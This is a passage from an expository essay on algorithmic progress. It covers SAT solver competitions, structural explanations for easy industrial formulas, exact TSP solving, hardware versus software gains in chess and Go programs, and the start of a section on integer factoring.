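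The table also shows why the total gain can't be divided neatly between hardware and solvers. Compared with running the old solvers on the 1999 computer, switching only the computer adds 27 solved instances and switching only the solvers adds 41. Switching both adds 138, about twice the sum. The new solvers add more instances on the 2019 computer (111), perhaps partly because developers tuned them for modern machines. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, yet on the 1999 computer it solved 29 fewer instances than the older Glucose.

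The design has other limitations. Both computers ran recent operating systems and compilers, so the old hardware also benefited from newer software other than the solvers. The instances had to fit on a 1999 machine, which ruled out the very large ones that modern solvers were built to handle. Counting solved instances doesn't give a speedup factor, so these results can't yield an annual rate like those for MILP.

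One result conflicts with the SAT Museum. In Fichte and colleagues' comparison, GRASP beat zChaff on both computers, by 73 to 48 on the old one, but in the Museum's large test Chaff solved more than twice as many instances as GRASP. The Museum's comparison is probably more reliable, because Biere and colleagues looked for conflicting answers and fixed bugs that made some old solvers give wrong ones, while Fichte and colleagues didn't check whether the solvers' answers were correct.

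### Have solvers stopped improving?

Marques-Silva argued in 2019, and Sakallah in 2023, that there had been no major breakthrough in solver performance for close to two decades. Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum partly in response. They found that newer solvers beat older ones on instances from every competition they tested, with "quantum leaps every 3-5 years" and slower progress in between.

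Both sides have a stake in the question. Marques-Silva and Sakallah wrote GRASP, and Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they enter or organize the competitions and benefit if solvers appear to be improving. Biere and colleagues also point out that developers tune new solvers on old competition instances, so they included instances from 2022, which the solvers' developers could not have seen, and found the same pattern.

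A less obvious bias comes from how organizers choose instances. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers discarded every newly submitted instance that MiniSat could solve within ten minutes. MiniSat and the solvers before it were bound to do badly on what was left, so the 2020 set exaggerates progress since MiniSat.

The critics' best evidence comes from a different use of solvers, MaxSAT, in which a program calls a SAT solver repeatedly to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, which found that the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat for this purpose, except on two families of instances. But on another task that also involves repeated calls, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin. Progress in the competitions has evidently helped some users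 much more than others.

Progress stalled from 2016 to 2018, then recovered in 2019 and 2020. Biere and colleagues found that the winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018 solved 179, 181 and 191 of the 2020 instances, while the 2019 winner solved 206 and the 2020 winner, Kissat, solved 248. The median entrant also improved. On the same instances and identical hardware, the median entrant of 2019 did better than the best entrants of the three previous years, and the median entrant of 2020 nearly matched the best of 2019.

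Ideas can spread this quickly because entrants must publish their source code and a description of their solver. Froleyks and colleagues describe how new solvers are built on earlier ones, with different teams adding one technique at a time to the same MapleSAT code. SAT developers therefore probably never built up a backlog of unused ideas like the one behind CPLEX's 1998 gain, which may be one reason their later progress came in smaller steps.

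None of the later leaps was a jump in AI Impacts' sense, at least on the 5,355 instances. SatELite, which won in 2005, solved 456 more instances than BerkMin had two years earlier. The best count had been rising by about 214 a year since Chaff, so this gain equaled just over two years of progress. Kissat solved 246 more than the 2018 winner had two years earlier. Even at the slow pace of 2016 to 2018, about 35 a year, that gain would have taken seven years, which makes it a discontinuity of five years.

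The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a breakthrough. Marques-Silva and Sakallah could fairly point out that every winner is still a CDCL solver. But the best solver in 2021 could handle 74% of the 5,355 instances, up from 50% in 2006, and anyone whose problem was among the additional 24% could now solve it.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Kissat won the main track of the 2020 competition by solving 264 of 400 instances, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 under the same limit, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The winning total fell to 276 in 2026, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, the research group behind that year's winning parallel solver.

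The organizers choose a new set of instances each year, and the sets differ in difficulty, so these results don't mean that solvers improved by a quarter and then got worse. In 2020, nobody knew beforehand whether 130 of the 400 instances had a solution, compared with 62 in 2025. The computers had 128 GB of memory in 2020 and 30 GB in 2025. For 2026, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed for 300 to 600 instances.

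Rerunning old and new solvers on one machine is more informative. Biere and colleagues compared the 2020 version of Kissat with a new version from 2024. The new version solved 301 of the 2022 instances, up from 276, and 290 of the 2023 instances, up from 220. It then won all three gold medals in the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*.

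The larger gain on the 2023 instances should be treated with caution because it may partly reflect which instances entrants submitted. That year's winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, used a technique that adds variables to shorten a formula. For example, a formula with a clause for every pairing of 100 variables with 100 others has 10,000 clauses. Adding one variable that determines which of the two groups must be entirely true reduces these to 200. SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 285 of the 2023 instances, 65 more than the 2020 version of Kissat, but it solved four fewer than Kissat on the 2022 instances. Entrants must submit instances of their own, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted ones that suited this kind of technique.

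The leading solvers of 2025 and 2026 are still versions of Kissat. Codel and colleagues list another Kissat version in second place in 2025, with 321 instances solved to the winner's 327. The winner solved ten more of the formulas that have solutions and four fewer of those that don't.

The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that finds symmetries. If a factory has ten identical machines, every schedule has about 3.6 million equivalent versions that differ only in which machine is which. A solver that has ruled out one version may have to rule out the others separately. Satsuma adds clauses that exclude many of these duplicates, and Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) found in *Satsuma* that it made Kissat faster on competition instances. The combination improves on the solvers of 2020 by adding to the same underlying program.

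The 2026 results also show that extra computing helps little with the instances that remain. The main-track winner had one processor core for 5,000 seconds per instance. Mallob, SAtRes' parallel solver, also used Satsuma and had 800 cores for 200 seconds, 32 times as much computing. It solved 301 instances, 25 more than the main-track winner. Four years of work on Kissat had also added 25 solved instances, on the 2022 set, with no extra computing.

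## Why many NP-hard instances are solved in practice

In 2010, Vardi described a contrast between the huge formulas that SAT solvers can handle and the small ones they cannot solve. That contrast has since grown. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that solvers now easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. Most of these formulas come from testing and verifying hardware and software.

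NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show which formulas are easy, and neither do proven bounds on running time. In 1998 the best bound for a formula with m clauses was 1.239^m steps, ignoring polynomial factors. *An Improved Upper Bound for SAT* (Chu, Xiao and Zhang, 2020) lowered it to 1.2226^m. For 1,000 clauses, that reduces the guaranteed maximum from about 10^93 steps to about 10^87, which is still far too many to run. Over roughly the same 22 years, practical solvers progressed from GRASP to Kissat.

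Vardi complained that researchers had no understanding of why the techniques in modern solvers work so well. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), who review the proposed explanations in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, find that a gap in understanding persists. Most of the proposals assume that industrial formulas share some structure that solvers exploit. To explain the solvers' success, that structure would have to predict solving times on real formulas, and researchers would have to prove that formulas with it are easy to solve.

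### Structure in industrial formulas

One proposed explanation is that industrial formulas have small backdoors, which are sets of variables whose values, once fixed, let unit propagation settle the rest of the formula. With a known backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs at most 2^20 quick trials, about a million, however long the formula is. For formulas that have solutions, researchers usually measure a weaker kind of backdoor, for which only one choice of values has to work. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, cite earlier findings that these weaker backdoors often contain about 1% of the variables in industrial formulas and about 50% in random ones. But 1% of a million variables is 10,000, and a limit of 2^10,000 trials is far too high to explain why solvers finish quickly.

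Another proposal is that the formulas have low width. Width is measured on a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. If the width is low, an algorithm can cut the graph into a sequence of parts that share only a few variables. It can then process the parts in order, storing only which values of the shared variables are still possible. The running time is exponential in the width but not in the length of the formula. However, many industrial formulas have large widths, and solvers still solve them easily.

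A third proposed explanation is community structure, in which variables form groups with many links inside each group and few to the outside. Modularity measures this as the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share expected by chance. In Zulkoski and colleagues' data, it averaged 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) shows that SAT remains NP-hard even for formulas with good community structure. A hard random formula can sit inside one community, or in the links between communities, without lowering modularity much.

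Zulkoski and colleagues tested how well these properties predict the solving time of the 2016 competition winner. The table shows their results for industrial formulas from earlier competitions. Each percentage is the share of the variation in the logarithm of solving time that a model explains. Every model also uses some measure of formula size.

| Property | Variation explained | Proof that favorable formulas are easy |
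|---|---|---|
| Size only | 3% | No |
| Backdoors | 4% | Yes |
| Width | 5% | Yes |
| Communities | 6% | No |
| Best combination of five measures | 29% | No |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because each row covers a different set of formulas. Computing many of the properties takes longer than solving the formula, so Zulkoski and colleagues couldn't measure all of them on every formula.

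Solving times were much easier to predict for 4,968 formulas that all came from one program-testing tool, where size alone explained 84% of the variation. Someone whose formulas all come from one source may therefore predict solving times quite well, even though nobody can say what makes industrial formulas easy in general.

Li and colleagues got much better predictions by looking for communities within communities. They expected formulas describing engineered systems to have this structure because engineers tend to build systems from modules that contain smaller modules. Their model explained 83% of the variation across all types of formula and 74% for verification formulas. It used a more flexible statistical method than Zulkoski and colleagues' model, which may account for part of the improvement. Li and colleagues left out formulas that the solver couldn't finish in 5,000 seconds, so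 the model doesn't cover the hardest ones. They couldn't prove that formulas with this structure are easy, and they constructed formulas that have several versions of the structure but still require very long proofs.

Li and colleagues' best predictors also included a measure of how often clauses merge. When CDCL combines two clauses, the result is usually longer than either. For example, (a or b or x) and (c or d or not x) give (a or b or c or d). But (a or b or x) and (a or b or not x) merge into the shorter clause (a or b), which rules out four times as many assignments as (a or b or c or d). Formulas that allow many merges should therefore be easier to solve. Singh and colleagues consider the evidence for this limited, and say it is unclear whether industrial formulas consistently allow many merges.

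Singh and colleagues propose their own explanation, with a theorem that covers one realistic family of formulas. Suppose an engineer wants to verify that a circuit gives the same result for a + b as for b + a. The formula describes two copies of the circuit with swapped inputs, and it is satisfiable only if some output bit can differ. A solver can work through both copies stage by stage, and after each stage it needs to store only the fact that corresponding wires carry equal values. Singh and colleagues call this division into stages, together with the facts stored after each one, a proofdoor. They prove that formulas with small proofdoors have proofs of polynomial length, and that the formulas for floating-point addition have small proofdoors.

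The theorem doesn't show that a real solver will find those proofs, because it assumes an idealized CDCL solver that always guesses correctly. For some formulas about arithmetic on n-bit numbers, dividing the formula in the wrong place requires a summary of at least 2^n clauses, even when a good division keeps every summary short. Singh and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every family of formulas, whether the family has short proofs, so a complete explanation of which formulas are easy may not exist.

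### Where solvers fail

Random formulas are the best-studied hard cases. In random 3-SAT, a generator picks three variables for each clause and negates each one with probability one half. Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and r clauses per variable has on average 2^n × (7/8)^(rn) solutions. This average falls below one when r exceeds about 5.2, and large formulas beyond that point almost never have a solution. Formulas actually change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at a lower r, about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average.

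Solving times peak near this threshold. With far fewer clauses, solutions are plentiful, and with far more, the solver runs into contradictions early. The ratio of clauses to variables doesn't explain why some industrial formulas are harder than others, though, since easy and hard formulas can have the same ratio.

Random formulas also lack weakly connected parts that a solver could handle separately. Li and colleagues found that in random formulas the number of links between the largest communities grows in proportion to the number of variables, while in verification formulas it grows more slowly. Graphs in which every large group has many links to the rest are called expanders, and most proofs that a formula is hard for CDCL rely on this property. Zulkoski and colleagues had to take the random formulas for their comparison from the 2007 and 2009 competitions, because those from recent competitions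 were too difficult for CDCL solvers.

Some highly regular formulas are hard too. The pigeonhole formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this takes 110 variables and 561 clauses. Counting the pigeons and holes shows that the claim is false, but resolution, the rule by which CDCL combines clauses, has no efficient way to count. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof for these formulas has exponential length, as Buss (2018) recalls in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*. A CDCL solver needs at least as many steps as the shortest such proof, however fast its code is.

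This limit applies to resolution, and another method may avoid it. Clauses that exclude symmetrical solutions, like those the 2026 competition winner used, don't follow from the original formula by resolution, so Haken's theorem doesn't cover a solver that adds them. Even when a short resolution proof exists, a solver may not find it, because finding short proofs is NP-hard.

Formulas that encode ciphers may be hard for every method. Such a formula describes an encryption algorithm together with a known message and its encrypted version, and a solution reveals the key. Cipher designers try to remove any pattern that would make the key easier to find. Buss gives formulas of this general kind, which reverse functions that are easy to compute in one direction, as examples that researchers expect, but have not proved, to be hard for any feasible procedure. Li and colleagues' model also did worst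 on cryptographic formulas, explaining 48% of the variation, and they say no experiment has yet shown why these formulas are hard for CDCL.

### The traveling salesman problem

The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of stops. The best algorithms with a proven bound take roughly 2^n steps for n stops. The October 2026 refutation of the exponential time hypothesis didn't change this, as Fortnow explains in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For 81,998 stops, 2^n has more than 24,000 digits.

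In March 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues proved that they had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The tour would take an estimated 178 days, and no other order of stops would reduce that estimate by even a second, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

The proof came from Concorde, a program that uses the same branch-and-bound and cutting-plane methods as MILP solvers. Concorde gives every link between two stops a value from 0 to 1 and requires the values at each stop to add up to 2, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. If six stops form two distant groups of three, two separate triangles also satisfy this rule, even though they aren't a single tour. A further constraint excludes them by requiring the values of the links between the groups to add up to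 at least 2. There is one such constraint for almost every way of dividing the stops into two groups, so Concorde adds only those that its current solution violates.

The table shows how much work the largest road-map problems took, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. Processor time is the total in years on a single core.

| Stops | Year | Subproblems searched | Processor time | Elapsed time |
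|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean tour has 65% more stops than the tour of UK pubs but took less than a fifth of the processor time. The team spent longer looking for cutting planes and compared 16 options before each branch, which made the search far smaller. They acknowledge that they may have been lucky with this map, because such computations take too much processor time to repeat often enough to find out. Researchers had already solved a larger problem in 2006, with 85,900 stops from a chip design, using about 136 years of processor time.

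Much smaller problems can be harder. Concorde found the best tour of 383 Korean mountains in 0.88 seconds on a desktop Mac, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*. But Zhong (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Integraliy Ratio of the Subtour LP*, constructed a 52-stop problem that took Concorde more than two days to solve.

Zhong and Stefan Hougardy had earlier found a simple way to construct hard problems, which is to place stops at regular intervals along the sides of an equilateral triangle and along the lines from its corners to its center. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (Hougardy and Zhong, 2018) reports that one such arrangement of 200 stops took Concorde more than a million times as long as an ordinary problem of similar size. As the number of stops grows, the length of the shortest tour approaches 4/3 of the length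 that the relaxation gives. Because this gap is so wide, Concorde can discard few branches early and has to keep branching.

Concorde's running time can grow exponentially even when the gap is tiny, as it does on problems that Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*. For these problems, the model needs exponentially many of the constraints that exclude separate loops. If too many are missing, a set of loops is shorter than the best tour.

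Randomly placed stops are less of an obstacle for traveling salesman solvers than random clauses are for satisfiability solvers. *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) cites a finding by Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle that the median time the solver Concorde takes on n random stops in a square grows as about 1.24^√n. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 4,000 stops multiplies the time by about 900. If the time grew as 2^n, adding ten stops would have about the same effect. Even random stops have some structure, because two stops that are both close to a third must also be close to each other.

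### Near-optimal answers

Most people who plan routes don't need a proof that their route is the shortest. Keld Helsgaun of the Korean team maintains LKH, a program that looks for good tours without proving anything about them. Within an hour of receiving the map of bars, he had a tour only 0.09% longer than the shortest, a difference of less than four hours on a 178-day walk. The next day he found a shortest possible tour. Nearly all of the 44 years of processor time therefore went into proving that no better tour exists.

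Theory limits the tour quality a fast algorithm can guarantee for every map, but the algorithm may do better than its guarantee on a particular one. For points in a plane, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour. Hougardy and Zhong note that this isn't possible in general when the only requirement on distances is that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within 1/122 (about 0.8%) of the optimum unless P equals NP. OpenAI's work on the Unique Games Conjecture, included in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), concerns similar limits for other problems.

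Near-optimal answers are valuable when a slightly worse answer is only slightly more expensive, as with routes and schedules. They don't help someone who needs to know whether a chip can ever give a wrong result, and a key with most of its bits correct generally doesn't decrypt a message. A fast approximate method can therefore give some users a new ability and do nothing for others, even if both groups have NP-hard problems.

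### Predicting which instances are hard

Researchers can predict how hard an instance will be to solve without explaining why. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that chooses a solver for each formula. Always using the best solver overall wastes time, because a solver that does poorly on average may be far faster than the others on some formulas. The program first runs two solvers briefly to deal with easy formulas. If neither succeeds, it measures features of the formula, estimates how long each available solver would take using a statistical model fitted to past runs, and runs the solver with the shortest estimate.

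SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition by estimating how well existing solvers would perform on each formula and choosing among them accordingly. Performance can therefore improve noticeably without a new solving method. But the estimates are based on past formulas and may be poor for a new type.

### Which speedups carry over

A large speedup on industrial formulas doesn't imply a similar one on random formulas or ciphers. Forecasters need to know which structure a new method exploits and whether the problems they care about have it. Faster code for clause learning, for instance, helps with formulas that have short resolution proofs, but can't shorten the long ones that pigeonhole formulas require.

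Small changes in a formula's structure can also outweigh large speedups. Li and colleagues generated artificial formulas with nested communities and changed one feature at a time. When they increased the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20, the solving time rose from about five seconds to more than 5,000, enough to cancel out a thousandfold speedup.

NP-hardness alone is a weak reason to think that AI can't do a task, since the instances that matter may be easy. Progress on industrial formulas gives just as little reason to expect progress on every NP-hard problem. If Li and colleagues are right that formulas get their structure from the systems they describe, a new method for verifying chips is more likely to help verify software, which people also build from nested modules, than to help break a cipher.

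## Chess and Go programs

A chess program only has to choose better moves than its opponent. Unlike Concorde, it doesn't have to prove that its answer is the best one, so developers can replace exact calculation with good estimates. Over the past decade, neural networks have come to produce many of these estimates.

### How game programs search

A game program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead leads to 10,000 positions and looking six ahead leads to a million. Chess and Go branch faster. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible move sequences and Go has about 130,000. No program can follow most games to the end, so a traditional chess program stops after some number of moves and scores the position with a handwritten formula that adds up points for pieces, pawn structure, king safety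 and similar features.

Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of the tree. Suppose it has worked out that move A leaves it a pawn ahead after the opponent's best reply. It then examines move B and finds a reply that leaves it a knight behind. The opponent could choose that reply, so B can't be better than A, and the program skips the remaining replies to B. Like bounding in an MILP solver, this never changes the result of the search. How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it always tried the best move first, it would need to score only 1,999 of the million positions in the six-move example.

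Alpha-beta did poorly in Go because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) explains, developers struggled to find any reasonable formula for scoring a board. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, needs no such formula. It starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it adds it to its tree, finishes the game with random moves, and updates the win rate of every move along the path. After thousands of simulated games, it plays the move it has tried most often. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) notes that MCTS also has the advantage of growing its tree deepest where the moves look most promising.

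AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed in 2017, replaces both the handwritten formula and the random games with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns. Given a position, the network estimates the final result and assigns a probability to each move. At first its outputs are random. AlphaZero plays games against itself, using the network to guide an MCTS search. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the results of those games, and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favored. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

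AlphaZero's neural network greatly reduced the amount of searching. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, examined 70 million. The program can still win even though the network misjudges some positions. But if an MILP solver discarded a branch because of a wrong guess, it could miss the optimum, and its proof of optimality would be invalid.

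### How much came from faster computers

Programmers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. That is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

Unlike the time a solver needs to find a correct answer, an Elo rating is relative. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that a rating holds only within the group of players that produced it. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in games between Stockfish versions, but only 379 points ahead on a list that included many other programs.

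*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that chess programs' ratings rose in an almost straight line from about 1,500 points in the mid-1960s to 3,200 in 2011, or about 37 points a year.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines how much computing power contributed to progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, it fits a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and calculates how much of the variation in performance the line explains. The share ranges from 49% for Go to 94% for three-day weather forecasts.

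For chess the figure was 88%, based on 31 programs. The ratings came from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. For Go, Thompson and colleagues used 104 programs from 1990 onwards and inferred each program's rating from the ranks of its human opponents and the handicaps they gave or received. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go.

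The 88% doesn't mean that faster computers caused 88% of the improvement in chess, because algorithms improved over the same decades and a line fitted to computing power alone also includes the effect of those better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues also measured computing power in chess by positions examined per second, which rises when programmers write faster code. They acknowledge that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the algorithms needed to use it. AI Impacts, summarizing noisier estimates from Grace's 2013 survey, attributes about half of the progress in both games to hardware.

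### Old programs on new computers

Rerunning old programs separates the effects of hardware and software more directly. On a modern server, hippke played Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it about 941 rating points behind. Stockfish's rating at that speed was 3,630, so Rebel's was about 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium.

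A roughly 200-fold increase in computing therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its original hardware and Stockfish on a modern machine. Better software accounts for the other 77%. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, the faster computer should have added about 550 points.

One reason for the shortfall is that extra computing power helps less and less. In a discussion of the AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), hippke estimated that doubling a program's computing power adds about 300 points when it has very little, but only about 30 after ten more doublings. The share of progress due to hardware therefore depends on which years and machines a study compares.

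Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, released eight years later. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. These gains amount to 54% a year for algorithms and 30% for hardware. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives almost the same rate for Stockfish's algorithms, 55% a year, by converting its Elo gains into equivalent speedups. That is well over twice the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for MILP solvers.

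The opposite experiment runs a new program at the speed of an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), also by hippke, estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, on a 100 MHz desktop PC from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. The experiment limited how many positions Stockfish could examine but didn't reduce its memory to what such a PC would have had. Still, the estimate suggests that cheap hardware can be enough for an ability years before anyone has the software. But this software took two decades of accumulated improvements, so the result doesn't show that one algorithm could have been enough.

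Christiano's post distinguishes software that is better on any computer from software that is just better suited to large ones. Much of Stockfish's progress is of the first kind, since Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining 1/800 as many positions per move.

Neural networks have helped chess programs less on slow computers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works like AlphaZero, can outperform traditional programs on modern hardware. But to reach a rating of 3,000, which it can do on a 200 MHz Pentium, it needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8. Some older computers can't run its network at all. A new method may therefore look useless until computers are fast enough for it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found the same for some innovations in language models.

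### Two steps forward in Go

AI Impacts estimates that Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. A stone is roughly one rank, and ranks run from high kyu numbers down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with taking programs from about 10 kyu (a casual player) to 2 or 3 dan (a strong amateur).

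At the three-decade trend of one stone a year, this gain of 11 or 12 ranks equals 11 or 12 years of progress. It took several years, so by AI Impacts' method the discontinuity is probably a little under ten years, too small to count as a moderate jump. But the trend includes the years after 2006, and if progress before MCTS was slower, the jump was larger.

Some of the gain also came from bigger computers. In 2008 the developers of MoGo, one of the first programs to use MCTS, ran it on supercomputers. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for Go programs peaked that year and did not reach a new high until AlphaGo.

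Go programs had stalled at around 4 or 5 dan when DeepMind added neural networks to MCTS. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut had told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best humans.

A 5-dan amateur has about 2,500 points on the European Go Federation's scale, and Thompson and colleagues put the human champion at 3,800. At their average of 84 points a year, that difference is roughly 15 years of progress. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games, was rated 5,135, or roughly 31 years of progress above the 5-dan level. If the stall lasted five years, subtracting it leaves a jump of about ten years' progress to the champion's level in 2016, and about 25 to AlphaGo Zero's level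 a year later.

AlphaGo is therefore a good candidate for a moderate jump, although the size of the jump is uncertain. The calculation combines ratings from different groups of players, and games between programs may have inflated AlphaGo Zero's rating. On the other hand, the average of 84 points a year includes AlphaGo's own gains, which makes the jump look smaller.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo also used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. That can't fully explain AlphaGo's strength, because AlphaGo Zero was stronger and ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Much of the computing had moved from playing to training. A commenter on Christiano's post makes a similar point about KataGo, an open-source Go program. On one processor core, evaluating a single line of play per move, KataGo reaches 5 dan on a popular server,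 a rank older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. But nobody could plausibly have trained its network on the computers of 20 years earlier.

### Smaller steps in chess

Chess had no comparable jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings it examined. The most notable discontinuity, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, and it occurred partly because the tests used new hardware.

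AlphaZero's advance in chess was smaller still. In 100 games against the version of Stockfish that won a leading computer championship in 2016, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, or less than three years of progress at the long-run rate. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, the same algorithm beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to eight, with two draws, a lead of about 400 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress ratings in top-level chess, so the chess result may understate the difference in skill.

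The conditions make it hard to say how much of AlphaZero's lead came from the algorithm. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analyzed. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games during that time, equivalent to more than two years on a single TPU.

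AlphaZero's more important advance was its generality, which chess ratings alone would not have revealed. It learned to play three games at a superhuman level from only their rules, whereas Stockfish's developers had spent years refining a program for chess. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

In August 2020, Stockfish replaced its handwritten formula with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), first developed for shogi, but kept its alpha-beta search. Since a chess move changes only a few squares, the program can update part of the network's calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor, although Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine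 per second.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 points in two large tests, despite the slower search. Copeland equated a gain of just over 100 points with about two years of normal progress. Earlier progress may have been faster than that. Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* shows the ratings of successive Stockfish versions rising by about 500 points between December 2012 and December 2016 on identical hardware. At that pace, a gain of 93 points would take about nine months.

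*Estimating Idea Production* calls NNUE a discontinuity. By that paper's conversion, NNUE's 93-point gain is worth a 1.9-fold speedup, or about a year and a half of progress at 55% a year. This is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but a gain of that size from a single change stands out clearly in a record with more than 250 measurements.

As with clause learning, the method achieved more than its first results suggested. When developers removed the handwritten formula in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish's developers also report that version 17 can analyze games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

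Players needed no new hardware to benefit from NNUE, but training the networks took a lot of computing. The first ones learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had analyzed. The Stockfish project says the training process for version 18 can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero. Christiano wanted comparisons of old and new programs to exclude knowledge produced by large computers where possible, because counting it as better software could greatly overstate the returns to human research.

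## Integer factoring and the breaking of encryption

A slightly better chess program wins slightly more games, but a slightly better code-breaking program may be no use, because cutting the time to decrypt a message from 1,000 years to 500 still leaves the message safe. Progress in code-breaking matters a great deal, but only once it makes an attack feasible.

Integer factoring, or splitting a whole number into primes, has a long public record of such progress. The RSA encryption method, which three MIT researchers introduced in 1977, relies on factoring being hard. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, while no published method can recover them from a 2,048-bit product (617 digits) on existing computers.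 A key remains safe until someone can factor its product for an amount they are willing to pay.

Factoring is a search problem whose solutions are easy to check by multiplying, but most researchers don't believe it is NP-hard. If someone asks whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, the full list of its prime factors quickly proves the answer either way. For SAT, a satisfying assignment proves "yes", but nobody knows a way to give a short proof of "no" for every unsatisfiable formula. If factoring were NP-hard, short proofs of "no" would exist for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider unlikely. A better factoring algorithm therefore needn't help with SAT or scheduling.

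### From trial division to the quadratic sieve

The simplest method, trial division, tries every possible divisor up to the square root of the number. For a 1,024-bit number, that is about 10^154 candidates.

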